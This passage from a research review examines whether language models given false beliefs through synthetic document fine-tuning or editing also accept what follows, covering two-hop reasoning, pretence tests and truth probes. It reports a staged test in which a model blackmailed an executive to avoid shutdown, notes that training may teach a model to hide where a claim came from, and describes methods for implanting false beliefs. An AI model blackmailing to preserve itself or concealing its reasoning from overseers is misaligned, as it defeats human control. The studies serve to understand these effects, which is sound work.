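h is the list of activations at the end of "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya" in the model being trained, and e is the list for "Latvia" when the original model reads the neutral sentence. Both come from the layer where the model finishes using the bridge. Reducing L_read makes the activations that later layers receive from the description more like those from the name. L_keep penalizes changes to the activations for three other subjects of the same relation, and the weight w is 3.

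The table shows the share of 213 two-hop questions that the models answered correctly without writing out their reasoning. The edited fact supplies the bridge in every question. CaKE is the method that adds practice reasoning questions, and AlphaEdit changes weights directly.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, true facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
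| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

CaKE did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, which is evidence against the idea that the models only needed more practice at reasoning. With LEGIBLE, the models combined new facts more often than they had combined facts they already knew. Under stricter scoring, which rejected answers that also named the bridge or the old answer, LEGIBLE scored 45% to 53% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 11% to 21%.

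The repair also raised Llama 3 8B's score on Balesni and colleagues' questions about invented people, from 17% with ordinary fine-tuning to 49%, compared with 67% when the question named the bridge. It still helped in a somewhat larger model. Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights scored 38% on the MQuAKE questions with ordinary fine-tuning and 78% with LEGIBLE.

Leakage explains little of this. Unlike the methods that add consequences by hand, LEGIBLE trains only on A and the model's own descriptions of the bridge. The answer to 31 of the 213 questions appeared as a word in the edit sentences or their paraphrases, but LEGIBLE still scored 57% to 66% without those questions. It also did about as well on the roughly three quarters of questions that described the bridge in words it hadn't trained on.

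The remedy made models forget between 34% and 54% of the facts they had known about other subjects of the same relation, depending on the model, though ordinary fine-tuning made them forget more. Shi trained on one sentence and a few paraphrases per fact, so these results don't establish that models trained with SDF store premises in the same unusable form. SDF documents use a premise in many contexts, which might make the network more likely to store it where later layers can access it.

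### Whether the network can use the link

The link still worked in Shi's experiments, but it can fail. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small eight-layer models from scratch on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 made-up entities. They built two-hop training examples from 95% of the facts, and the models learned the remaining 5% only as single facts.

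After long training, the models could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact came from the 95%, even when the first did not. But if the second fact came from the 5%, their accuracy stayed near chance, although they knew both facts.

Zhang and colleagues trace the failure to a difference between the lower and upper layers. When a model learns a single fact, such as Latvia's official language, its lower layers find "Latvian" and its upper layers only turn that into a word. In a two-hop question, the lower layers must first find Latvia, so the upper layers have to look up the language. They learn to do this only for facts that were the second step of a two-hop question in training. Two findings support this explanation. A simple linear formula predicted the output from the layer-five activations almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions. And when the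 researchers trained the upper layers to look up the facts that had not been a second step from activations, the models improved substantially on the questions they had failed.

The researchers also tried a looped model, which runs the same four layers twice, so the second run can use whatever the layers have learned about single facts. With made-up entities, this model scored 97% when only the second fact came from the 5%, and 84% when both did. On text built from real Wikidata facts, the scores were 79% and 66%. These were small models trained for the task, with a single loop, so the scores are weak evidence about large chat models.

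This account could explain both of Balesni and colleagues' main results. The birthplaces of the invented spouses in the 243 new chains had never served as a second step, whereas the creator of Scala may well have done so in the pretraining text. If the account is right, models should also struggle when A has to be the second step. In Shi's tests, models edited with AlphaEdit correctly answered only 2% to 12% of the questions where the edited fact came second and its subject was the unnamed bridge. That makes Park and colleagues' score of zero for AlphaEdit on Compositionality II easier to believe, though the two tests used different questions. Models given ordinary fine-tuning correctly answered 81% to 89% of the questions ending in the edited fact, but the answer to those questions is the same word they had been trained to produce, so repetition may account for much of that score.

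A model may also be able to recall the link but not to learn anything new from it. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, call such knowledge "inert". They gave each continent a random animal label, such as "crab" for Europe, and fine-tuned models to say that the emblem of Paris in a novel shows a crab, without ever mentioning the rule that linked animals to continents. They then tested whether the models would give Munich a crab too.

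They repeated this with 70 relations and 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, they measured how easily a simple classifier could read the original answer, such as "Europe", from the activations for a place name. It calculated

softmax(Wz + b),

where z is a summary of the activations in 16 numbers, W and b are fitted values, and softmax turns the results into probabilities for the possible answers. The easier it was to read a relation in this way, the better the new labels generalised. Across relations, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in every model. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.82 after the researchers controlled for how well the model recalled the relation, how common its subjects were in pretraining text, and the numbers of subjects and answers.

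Recall alone was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. This fits an earlier result in *Physics of Language Models* (2023). A model memorised biographies almost perfectly and was then trained on questions about some of the people, but it could answer none about the rest. It did better on these questions when the text of the biographies was varied. Recalling a fact in one form therefore doesn't guarantee that later training can build on it.

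Mehri and Schütze's evidence is correlational, and they distinguish the generalisation they study from strict entailment. Their models extended a pattern from many examples, while propagation tests usually check whether a model accepts what follows from one premise. The fictional setting also meant that the new labels didn't contradict anything. Still, their results suggest caution about measuring the link by stating A in the prompt. A model may pass that test because it can recall the link when it sees A, even if the link is stored in a form that fine-tuning on A can't use.

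### What next-word training does to the inference

In many controlled studies of two-hop questions, a model learns to predict only the answer. Language models normally learn to predict every word, and *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) found that learning to predict every word can damage the inference.

In one experiment, small models were trained on 10,000 single facts about two separate groups of invented entities. Only one group appeared in two-hop training sentences, which combine two facts. The models then had to answer two-hop questions about the other group. An ordinary eight-layer model and two looped models from earlier designs never got more than 1.2% right.

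The researchers therefore built Baton, a family of looped models that pass the bridge to the second run as its word embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word when it enters the first layer. The table gives the average results over six runs of one version.

| What the model learned to predict | Highest score | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 99% | 99% |
| Every word | 78% | 49% |
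| Every word, using exact frequencies from the training text | 93% | 73% |
| Every word, using frequencies that treat all entities alike | 93% | 58% |

The last two rows test whether chance features of the training text caused the decline. After "the mother of Anna's", for example, the next word could be "birthplace" or "employer", and the text contains only some of the possibilities. Replacing the words with exact or evened-out frequencies raised the highest score but didn't prevent the later decline. With the evened-out frequencies, the decline disappeared when the model was no longer trained to predict the intermediate words of two-hop sentences.

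While the scores fell, the models still recalled every fact about the second group of entities. In 17 of 18 runs that predicted every word, they also still found the right bridge for at least 86% of the questions. The problem was in the second lookup. Zhang and Chen don't know how predicting the intermediate words causes this problem. They used one sentence format and models with only a few million weights, so it is unclear whether large models decline in the same way. If they do, a longer training run could make a model worse at inferring B even while it still recites A and the link perfectly.

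### Where the explanations agree and differ

In all of the two-hop studies, models could recall both facts and still fail to combine them, and their success depended partly on the form of the bridge (the entity that links the two facts). In one of Zhang and Chen's tests, Baton passed on its raw activations instead of the word embedding. Those activations identified the right bridge for at least 99.9% of the questions, yet the model answered no more than 3% of them correctly.

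In both Shi's work and Zhang and Chen's, the bridge has to look like what the next computation normally receives, though they seem to disagree about which form works. Baton, which depends on word embeddings, sends the bridge back to the first layer, where embeddings normally enter. Shi's training changed a much later layer, and the models scored only 25% to 27% when the description was trained to resemble the new entity's word embedding.

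The papers differ more clearly over the cause. Shi blames the way fine-tuning stores A, Zhang and colleagues blame upper layers that have never used the second fact in this way, and Zhang and Chen find a decline caused by the training targets. Supplying the correct bridge helps to tell these explanations apart. It roughly doubled the score in Shi's fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, but added at most 18 percentage points at the end of training in Zhang and Chen's models, so most of the failure there came from a later step. Shi's explanation has the most direct support for familiar links in large pretrained models, because the experiments used such models and changed the suspected cause. The other explanations become more plausible when the link is obscure or has rarely served as a second step.

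None of these studies tests a calculation. To get from the inverse cube law to one eighth when the distance doubles, a model has to recall the law and then do arithmetic with it. This may involve different parts of the network from looking up a language. The same difficulty may arise with calculations, but the evidence is indirect.

### A missing inference and an old answer

The two wrong answers about Lipnitskaya point to different failures. The model that answered "Latvia" gave the new fact but didn't use it to find a language. Shi found that between 25% and 56% of the errors after ordinary fine-tuning and CaKE were of this kind. The model that answered "Russian" may have looked up the official language of Russia, which would be a correct inference from the old version of A. Or it may have stored the connection between Lipnitskaya and Russian separately and not used her citizenship.

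Patching can help tell these explanations apart. When Shi patched the new bridge entity into the unedited models, they gave the new answer to 57% to 68% of the questions. Their old answers were therefore not much of an obstacle once the bridge entity had changed. Separately stored answers also can't explain the failures on questions about Balesni and colleagues' invented people, because the models had no old answers about them.

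MQuAKE's questions are unusual enough that models probably haven't memorised many of the answers. By contrast, many news reports state directly that Noah Lyles won the 100 metres in Paris, so the model can retrieve this in one lookup, while rejecting it takes more than one step. Lindsey and colleagues, cited by Balesni and colleagues, found both two-step reasoning and shortcuts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Training on A could therefore update the two-step route and leave a shortcut to the old answer intact.

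For premises like these, the most practical check is to compare the model's answers with and without written reasoning. If the model rejects Lyles's victory only when it can reason in writing, it can make the inference, and its answer without reasoning probably comes from its older knowledge of B. If it still says that Lyles won when A is in the prompt and it can reason in writing, storing A in a better form is unlikely to help.

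## What the results say about how belief is represented

A model that accepts both the premise and its consequence may be pretending and believe neither. An actor playing a physicist in a world where gravity follows an inverse-cube law will say that doubling the distance cuts the force to one eighth. A better actor will get more of the consequences right.

In an informal replication of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a system prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that honey spoils quickly because of its sugar, and to answer every question accordingly. The model scored 100% on four measures of belief: multiple-choice questions with the true answer among the options, multiple-choice questions without it, open questions, and a direct choice between the true and false claims. A copy that had learned the claim from 10,000 documents through SDF scored only about 50% to 80%.

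Nobody tells SDF models to pretend, so this doesn't mean that they are pretending. But training could teach a model to play a role that no prompt mentions, and these four measures wouldn't reveal it. A test of B wouldn't reveal it either, because a model playing the role well would also work out B. To distinguish pretence from belief, researchers need a situation that would give a pretending model a reason to stop.

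### Pretence under pressure

Slocum and colleagues created several such situations. They, too, told a model to pretend that a false claim was true, and it answered direct questions as if it believed the claim. When they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning, it did poorly. They gave SDF models an even more pointed instruction, telling the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". This lowered the models' agreement with the claims only slightly.

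In the replication, the pretending model still scored close to 100% after a warning that it had been fine-tuned on something false. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding, but the warning was milder and didn't ask for the model's real opinion, so a cooperative model could reasonably keep playing the role. How well a model keeps up the pretence depends on whether the new instruction clearly cancels the old one.

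In the Kansas example, voters rejected the abortion amendment. When told to answer according to its actual beliefs, the SDF model still replied that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. A model with the false claim in its system prompt replied that voters had defeated it.

Slocum and colleagues also asked models to find the errors in a text that stated the claim, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the claim over four turns. SDF models mostly kept to their claims, and some tried to persuade their opponent, while prompted models often gave in. But some of the opponent's arguments were weak. In the published Kansas debate, it told the SDF model that such a narrow margin could hardly have had such immediate legal effects, an objection that someone with a true belief could easily withstand. It never said that the voters had rejected the amendment.

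Stronger evidence had more effect. When a simulated web search returned the true account, SDF models became much less likely to assert the false one. But a search that returned the false account changed the original model's answers about as much, and that model had learned the truth in pretraining. Models evidently give a lot of weight to documents they are reading, so if a model abandons a claim after reading one, that is poor evidence that it never believed the claim.

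The researchers gave Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, up to about 1,200 tokens to question six implanted claims, and its agreement with them did not consistently drop. The model rarely changed an answer it had reached early in its reasoning. This makes the result weaker evidence that it believes the claims, because it would also stick to its early answers if it were only playing a role.

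Another way to distinguish belief from pretense is to ask questions where the false answer could hurt someone. A model that is pretending should stop if it cares about the user, while one that believes the claim won't see the danger. Slocum and colleagues found that a pretending model agreed with the false claim much less often than an SDF model did on these questions, at least for subtle claims and claims about events before the knowledge cutoff. The replication used a more extreme claim, that bleach is a good sports drink, and asked the models whether to drink it. The pretending model agreed only about 20% of the time, and the SDF model agreed even less often. But the SDF model had not learned the bleach claim very firmly, so its refusals may reflect weak training.

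These tests make pretence unlikely for most of the plausible claims. Pretence remains possible for the egregious ones, which many models abandoned when asked to criticise them. When the researchers placed complete true and false accounts side by side, neither SDF nor prompting produced much agreement with the egregious claims. Adding such a claim to an SDF model's system prompt even reduced agreement with it, perhaps because stating the claim openly makes the model more likely to check it.

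### What truth probes detect

A model could learn to defend a claim in every conversation and still represent it internally as false. Truth probes offer a way to look for this. To build one, researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, run the model on each and record its activations at the last token. They then fit a formula that predicts the label from the activations:

p = σ(w · a + b).

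As in the simpler probe used on the two small Llama models, a is the list of activations and σ turns the total into a probability. But this probe uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights w and the constant b that make the known labels most probable. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a statement's activations lie along it.

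Slocum and colleagues fitted such a probe on 200 true and false answers to questions about categories, such as whether a named airline is a company or a plant. They checked that it also worked on other simple statements. For each implanted claim, they then gave it pairs of true and false answers to the same question, such as the inverse square law and the inverse cube law. They counted the implant as successful only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

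By this test, SDF succeeded for most claims outside the egregious class, and so did putting the claim in the system prompt. This suggests that the probe partly measures what the model is going along with at the moment. Adding an instruction to answer according to actual beliefs lowered the probe's readings more for prompted claims than for SDF claims. When the statements appeared in ordinary conversations instead of multiple-choice questions, the probe often misclassified the untrained model's answers, so its readings there are less informative.

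An ordinary probe uses a direction learned from unrelated facts. It could miss other signs that the model treats implanted claims differently, so Slocum and colleagues also trained adversarial probes to find any direction that distinguishes the false claims. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects on which they had implanted nothing. They trained the probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. Testing on a new subject is essential because a probe with thousands of weights can find an accidental difference between almost any two small groups.

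These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. They failed on all the claims about events after the knowledge cutoff and on three of the five about earlier events. The researchers found no single direction that marked those claims as false while still marking true statements as true.

### Why a detectable difference need not be disbelief

A probe may detect how a model learned a claim instead of whether the model accepts it. Similarly, if a brain scan could show whether someone had learned a fact at school or from a newspaper, that wouldn't mean they doubted what they had read in the newspaper.

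Slocum and colleagues reduced this problem by implanting true claims with the same kind of documents. When they left those claims out of the probe's training data, the probe detected more of the false claims about events before the cutoff, presumably because it could now use traces of synthetic text. But the true claims don't remove every difference. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe activations as combinations of simpler patterns, to break the probe's direction down into recognisable features. Some features concerned falsehood, such as one that responds to conspiracy theories, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to things being normal and conventional. The synthetic documents often present their claims as surprising, and the probe may have used this.

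An association with surprise could still affect behaviour. When asked whether it had any surprising beliefs, an SDF model often named the implanted claim. People can hold beliefs they know to be unusual, so this isn't disbelief either. However, a capable model that knew about SDF might use such traces to work out which of its beliefs were implanted, and then start to doubt them.

Failing to find a difference is also limited evidence that none exists. Linear probes detect only linear differences, and the model might encode doubt in a more complicated way. The claims for which the probes found no difference were also the ones that conflicted least with the model's earlier training.

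### Training a model to believe its prompt

SDF needs a new training run for every set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model that would believe any claim placed in a special field of its system prompt, a method they call prompt-conditioned SDF. Each training document follows a system prompt whose field states the document's false claim. The researchers mask the prompt, like the tag in ordinary SDF, so the loss covers only the document. A model can predict these documents better by treating the field as a description of the world. The main training set had roughly 500,000 documents covering about 1,000 claims. It also contained some true claims, so that the model would not learn to treat the field as a sign of falsehood, and ordinary conversations where the field was empty or irrelevant.

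The tests used claims from outside the training set, so no training document about the false premise stated the consequence being tested. If the model gives the right consequence, it probably did not copy it from those documents.

Sutradhar and Roger define belief rate more strictly than Slocum and colleagues do. Their definition requires the model to act on the claim without mentioning the field or the system prompt, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B and 0.65 after training on 100 claims. It then rose by about 0.1 with each tenfold increase in claims, reaching 0.86 at 10,000. These figures may include answers that cite the prompt. Another comparison in the paper excludes such answers and finds rates of about 0.54 after 100 claims and 0.76 after 4,000.

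The trained model also used the claims when asked about their causal implications and in Fermi estimates. For egregious claims, subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff, it did so nearly as often as models each trained on a single claim. It did worse on claims about later events, which it tended to attribute to the prompt, and it cited the prompt much more often in practical tasks. It also gave up its claims more easily than an ordinary SDF model when challenged.

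In a further stage of reinforcement learning, the researchers rewarded the model for using a claim without naming its source. The belief rate rose again, but Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that this training may only have taught the model to hide where the claim came from. Model size may also matter. Before this stage, a model with 27 billion weights acted on about 90% of the claims, but most of this apparent belief was open compliance with the prompt. No more than 20% of its answers acted on a claim without citing the prompt.

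Claims about the model's own situation had no clear effect on a consequential decision. In a staged scenario, the 27-billion-weight model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It did so in 13 of 120 runs with no added claim and in 8 of 120 when the field contained the claim that the deployment was real. Its responses rarely mentioned suspicion of a test in either case, so the claim had little suspicion to remove.

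The causal and Fermi results suggest that models can often infer B from A when A is in the context and they treat it as established. These results don't show that a model can do the same when A is only in its weights, where fine-tuning may have stored it in a form that later layers can't use.

### Looking for signs of doubt

Since the model might have learned to hide its doubts, Sutradhar and Roger also examined its activations with a Jacobian lens. This method estimates how small changes to an intermediate layer's activations would affect the final layer, and uses the result to translate them into words. If hₗ is the list of activations at layer l, the translation is

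softmax(U · norm(Jₗhₗ)),

where Jₗ is the estimated effect on the final layer, norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and U is the matrix that turns final activations into scores for words. The researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring words were on a list that included "false", "mistaken" and their Chinese equivalents.

The table gives the average count across the middle layers just after the model had read the claim.

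| Model | Claim in the field | Words for falsehood in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF on one claim | The claim it was trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF on one claim | False claims implanted in other models | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False and new to the model | 0.013 |

The SDF result is encouraging because training a model on one falsehood removed signs of doubt about that claim but not about others. Prompt-conditioned SDF removed signs of doubt about any claim in the field. This result is harder to interpret because the model may have accepted the claims, or it may have learned not to check the field for errors.

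Another test partly supports the second possibility. The researchers put obviously false statements from outside the field in the system prompt. The count was 1.74 for the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 for the trained models. Training had therefore weakened the response to false statements in system prompts generally, but had almost eliminated it only inside the field. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same results, so an outdated lens alone doesn't explain the change.

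The count also didn't predict which claims the prompt-conditioned model would defend. Across 80 claims, its correlation with holding firm after two rebuttals was 0.03. After reinforcement learning, the correlation was −0.37, so the model was more likely to abandon claims with more signs of doubt. The lens can only detect thoughts that correspond to single words. A lack of doubt is also not the same as belief, since a novelist absorbed in a scene doesn't keep thinking that it is false.

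### The same answer with different resistance

Two believers can give the same answer and still differ in how much evidence it would take to change it. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen 20 heads in 40 should both give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. With no prior preference about the coin, the chance after k heads in n tosses is

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

After one more head, the first person should move to 60% and the second to only about 51%.

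Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used coins to measure this property, which they call the weight of a belief. They gave language models earlier evidence with a proportion π of heads, then m new tosses with a proportion κ, and fitted

later estimate = c + aπ + Sκ, with weight = m × a/S.

The weight is the number of new tosses that would affect the estimate as much as the old belief does. If an estimate depends four times as much on the old evidence as on 16 new tosses, the old belief has a weight of 64.

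In one test, a model read either a list of 64 tosses or a summary of how many were heads. A rational observer would treat the two alike. Li and colleagues selected cases where the list and the summary led to nearly the same estimate, then showed the model the same 16 new tosses. In four of six models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the list. In the fifth, it moved 2.5 times as far after the list. The sixth responded equally to both.

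Scale didn't solve the problem in the nine open models that Li and colleagues tested, which had between 8 and 397 billion parameters. The models treated evidence from 64 tosses as if it came from 20 to 53 tosses when it was given as a list, and from 9 to 151 when it was given as a summary. When three of the models wrote out the totals before answering, the range was 58 to 67 for both forms. Li and colleagues conclude that the models keep an answer without the evidence behind it, and estimate the weight of that evidence again from whatever text they can reread. Two of the three proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, came close to 64 in both forms. But the researchers couldn't switch off Claude Opus 5.5's reasoning step, and the proprietary models' replies don't show whether the weight comes from the answer itself or from computation before it.

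The result was even clearer in two of the smaller models when Li and colleagues changed activations directly, adding a vector that made the models predict as if they had seen a different share of heads. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the vector's effect remained in one model and 24% in the other, compared with 42% and 43% for a belief based on actual tosses. A neutral passage of similar length left the effect in place, so the new evidence must have weakened it. In a larger model with a different design, the added belief lasted about as well as one based on actual tosses.

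None of this involved fine-tuning, and beliefs about a coin may not behave like beliefs about gravity. But it shows that measurements of A leave out how a belief responds to new evidence. Two SDF runs could produce models that assert the cube law equally often, even though one stops asserting it after a single contrary document and the other doesn't. Li and colleagues suggest fine-tuning one model on examples that serve as evidence and another directly on the target probability, then comparing how the two respond to new evidence.

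The same idea could help test B. If a model accepts B because it accepts A, evidence that persuades it to drop A should also make it drop B, unless it has other grounds for B. If it has stored B separately, it may keep B. A researcher could show a model trained on cubic gravity a convincing document that supports the inverse square law but doesn't mention doubled distances, and then ask how the force changes when the distance doubles. A model that returned to the inverse square law but still answered "one eighth" would probably have learned that answer as a separate fact.

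### Four accounts of what the model has learned

The results so far are compatible with several views of what happens when a model comes to assert A.

| Account | What training on A does | What happens to B | What a probe on B should find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stored sentences | Adds one more statement to the model's store | The model rejects it, unless the documents stated it or the model reasons from A in writing | B still looks false |
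| Connected world model | Revises the model's picture of part of the world | The model accepts it, even without written reasoning | B looks true |
| A role | Teaches the model to answer like someone who believes A | The model accepts it for as long as it plays the role | B looks true only while the role is active |
| Fragments | Adds A alongside the old view, and context decides which one is active | The model accepts it in contexts that bring up A | B looks true in some contexts and false in others |

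Role-playing is easily confused with having fragmented beliefs. A model that plays a role has its own view and returns to it when honesty or safety requires, whereas a model with fragmented beliefs has two views, neither of which is the real one. People can have fragmented beliefs too. Someone may know that a friend has moved, tell others the new address, and still drive to the old one after work.

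The idea of separate sentences fits the reversal curse and much of the research on single-fact edits, where models often learn the new fact but miss what follows from it. The effect of repetition doesn't favour either view. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training models on mixtures of correct text and text with false answers to familiar questions, such as that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. The models gave the false answers 21% to 28% of the time when 10% of the text was false, and 79% to 91% of the time when 90% or more was false. This is consistent with separate sentences, but a reasoner who counted each document as evidence would also respond to the proportions.

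Silent inference is harder to explain on this account. In about 20% of cases, Llama 3 8B combined new facts about invented people with facts it had already learned, without writing out any reasoning. When researchers trained a model of similar size on the claim that mathematics varies by location, truth-probe scores rose for related statements and fell for their negations. If the model stored beliefs as a list of unconnected sentences, the scores would not change in this way unless the training documents happened to cover the related statements.

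Those same findings support a connected world model, as does the effect of cubic gravity on estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The ordinary probes of Slocum and colleagues add a little evidence. After SDF, they classified the old answer as false, which follows directly from A, but the documents may have taught this explicitly by describing the old answer as a mistake. However, a model with a fully connected world model should not use the cube law to solve problems and then identify it as an error in someone else's text, or be so unreliable at combining two facts when it has to answer immediately.

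The second objection needs a qualification, because models with seven or eight billion parameters also failed on nearly half of the two-hop questions about true facts. The facts a model learns in pretraining may themselves be only loosely connected. If so, a model could hold a false premise in the same way as its other knowledge and still not accept many of its consequences. A fair test would compare the false premise with a true fact of similar familiarity, but few of the studies do this.

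Role-playing explains the results for prompted claims well, since the model competently works out what follows from the claims but drops them when asked what it really thinks. It could also explain why the larger model trained by Sutradhar and Roger kept citing its prompt. It is a less convincing explanation for plausible claims implanted through SDF, which survive requests for honesty and questions where a wrong answer could do harm. Role-playing can't be ruled out even there, but a role that the model kept up in every situation, including dangerous ones, would be hard to tell from a belief, and calling it a role would not change what we predict the model will do.

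The view that beliefs are stored in fragments best fits the results for egregious claims. After SDF, the model has one account of gravity that it uses for physics problems and another that it uses when asked for criticism. Similarly, changing a skater's citizenship in a model didn't change the language it gave for her country. Li and colleagues found an example without additional training, in which Llama 3.1 8B used information to answer one question but not another. When the prompt listed 64 coin tosses, the model's prediction of the next toss followed the list closely (a slope of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match), but its stated estimate of how many heads to expect hardly did (a slope of 0.02). When the prompt stated the coin's rate instead, the estimate followed it and the prediction didn't.

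This account is hard to test because almost any pattern can be explained after the fact by supposing that the right fragment wasn't active. Researchers could test it by saying in advance which cues should bring up A. For instance, a prompt that mentions the derivation the synthetic documents attribute to Newton, without stating the law, should make a model more likely to answer "one eighth". The account is also less needed for claims about events after the knowledge cutoff, because the model has no older view that competes with the new one.

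The plausibility of a claim, the amount and variety of training text, and the method of implanting the claim all affect the outcome. Models may therefore represent different implanted claims in different ways, and each of these accounts may be right about some cases.

### What a probe on B would add

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by Herrmann and Levinstein, sets out four criteria that help show what is missing from the evidence. Accuracy requires the internal state to track the truth about things the model is in a position to know. An implanted claim is false by design, so researchers have to check accuracy on other statements, where training can make true and false harder to tell apart. Uniformity requires the same kind of state to work across subjects. Slocum and colleagues' probes transferred well to new subjects but less well from multiple-choice questions to conversations.

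Use requires the model to rely on the state when it produces its answers. A probe only reads the activations, so to test for use, researchers have to change the state and see whether the answer changes, as Shi did by patching in the name of a country. Coherence requires the states for different claims to fit together, so researchers have to probe B as well as A to test it.

Probing B would also rule out familiarity as an explanation. After SDF, a model has processed tens of thousands of documents that assert A, so a probe on A might respond to that repetition instead of to acceptance. The documents don't contain B, so repetition of B can't explain a change in the probe's reading of B from false to true.

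Scores from different models need a common scale, because training can narrow the gap between true and false statements. One option is to express each score relative to the averages for known statements:

position of B = (z_B − z_false)/(z_true − z_false),

where z is the probe's score w · a + b before σ turns it into a probability. A position of 0 means that B looks like an average false statement, and 1 means that it looks like an average true one. To take invented figures, suppose that training on A moves B from 0.05 to 0.40, and moves a matched claim that doesn't follow from A from 0.05 to 0.15. The difference of 0.25 is the part that general effects of the training don't explain.

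The truth-probe study of the two smaller Llama models came close to this design, but its probe did not clearly classify many of the related statements as false at the start. A better test would use a statement B that strictly follows from A and that the original model firmly rejects. The prompt should not mention A, since probes also classify prompted claims as true. Researchers could then compare the probe's reading of B with the model's answers. If the probe classifies B as false but the model reaches B in writing, the model is probably working it out when asked. If the probe classifies B as true and the model also gives B immediately, either the model's stored view has changed or it has inferred B without writing out the steps.

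Intervening on A would help decide between those last two possibilities. Researchers could restore the activations that carry the cube law to their values in the original model, then ask again about doubling the distance. If the answer returned to "one quarter", that would mean the model had been using A to reach B. If it stayed at "one eighth" even though the intervention had removed the cube law from the computation, the model would have to be getting B from somewhere else.
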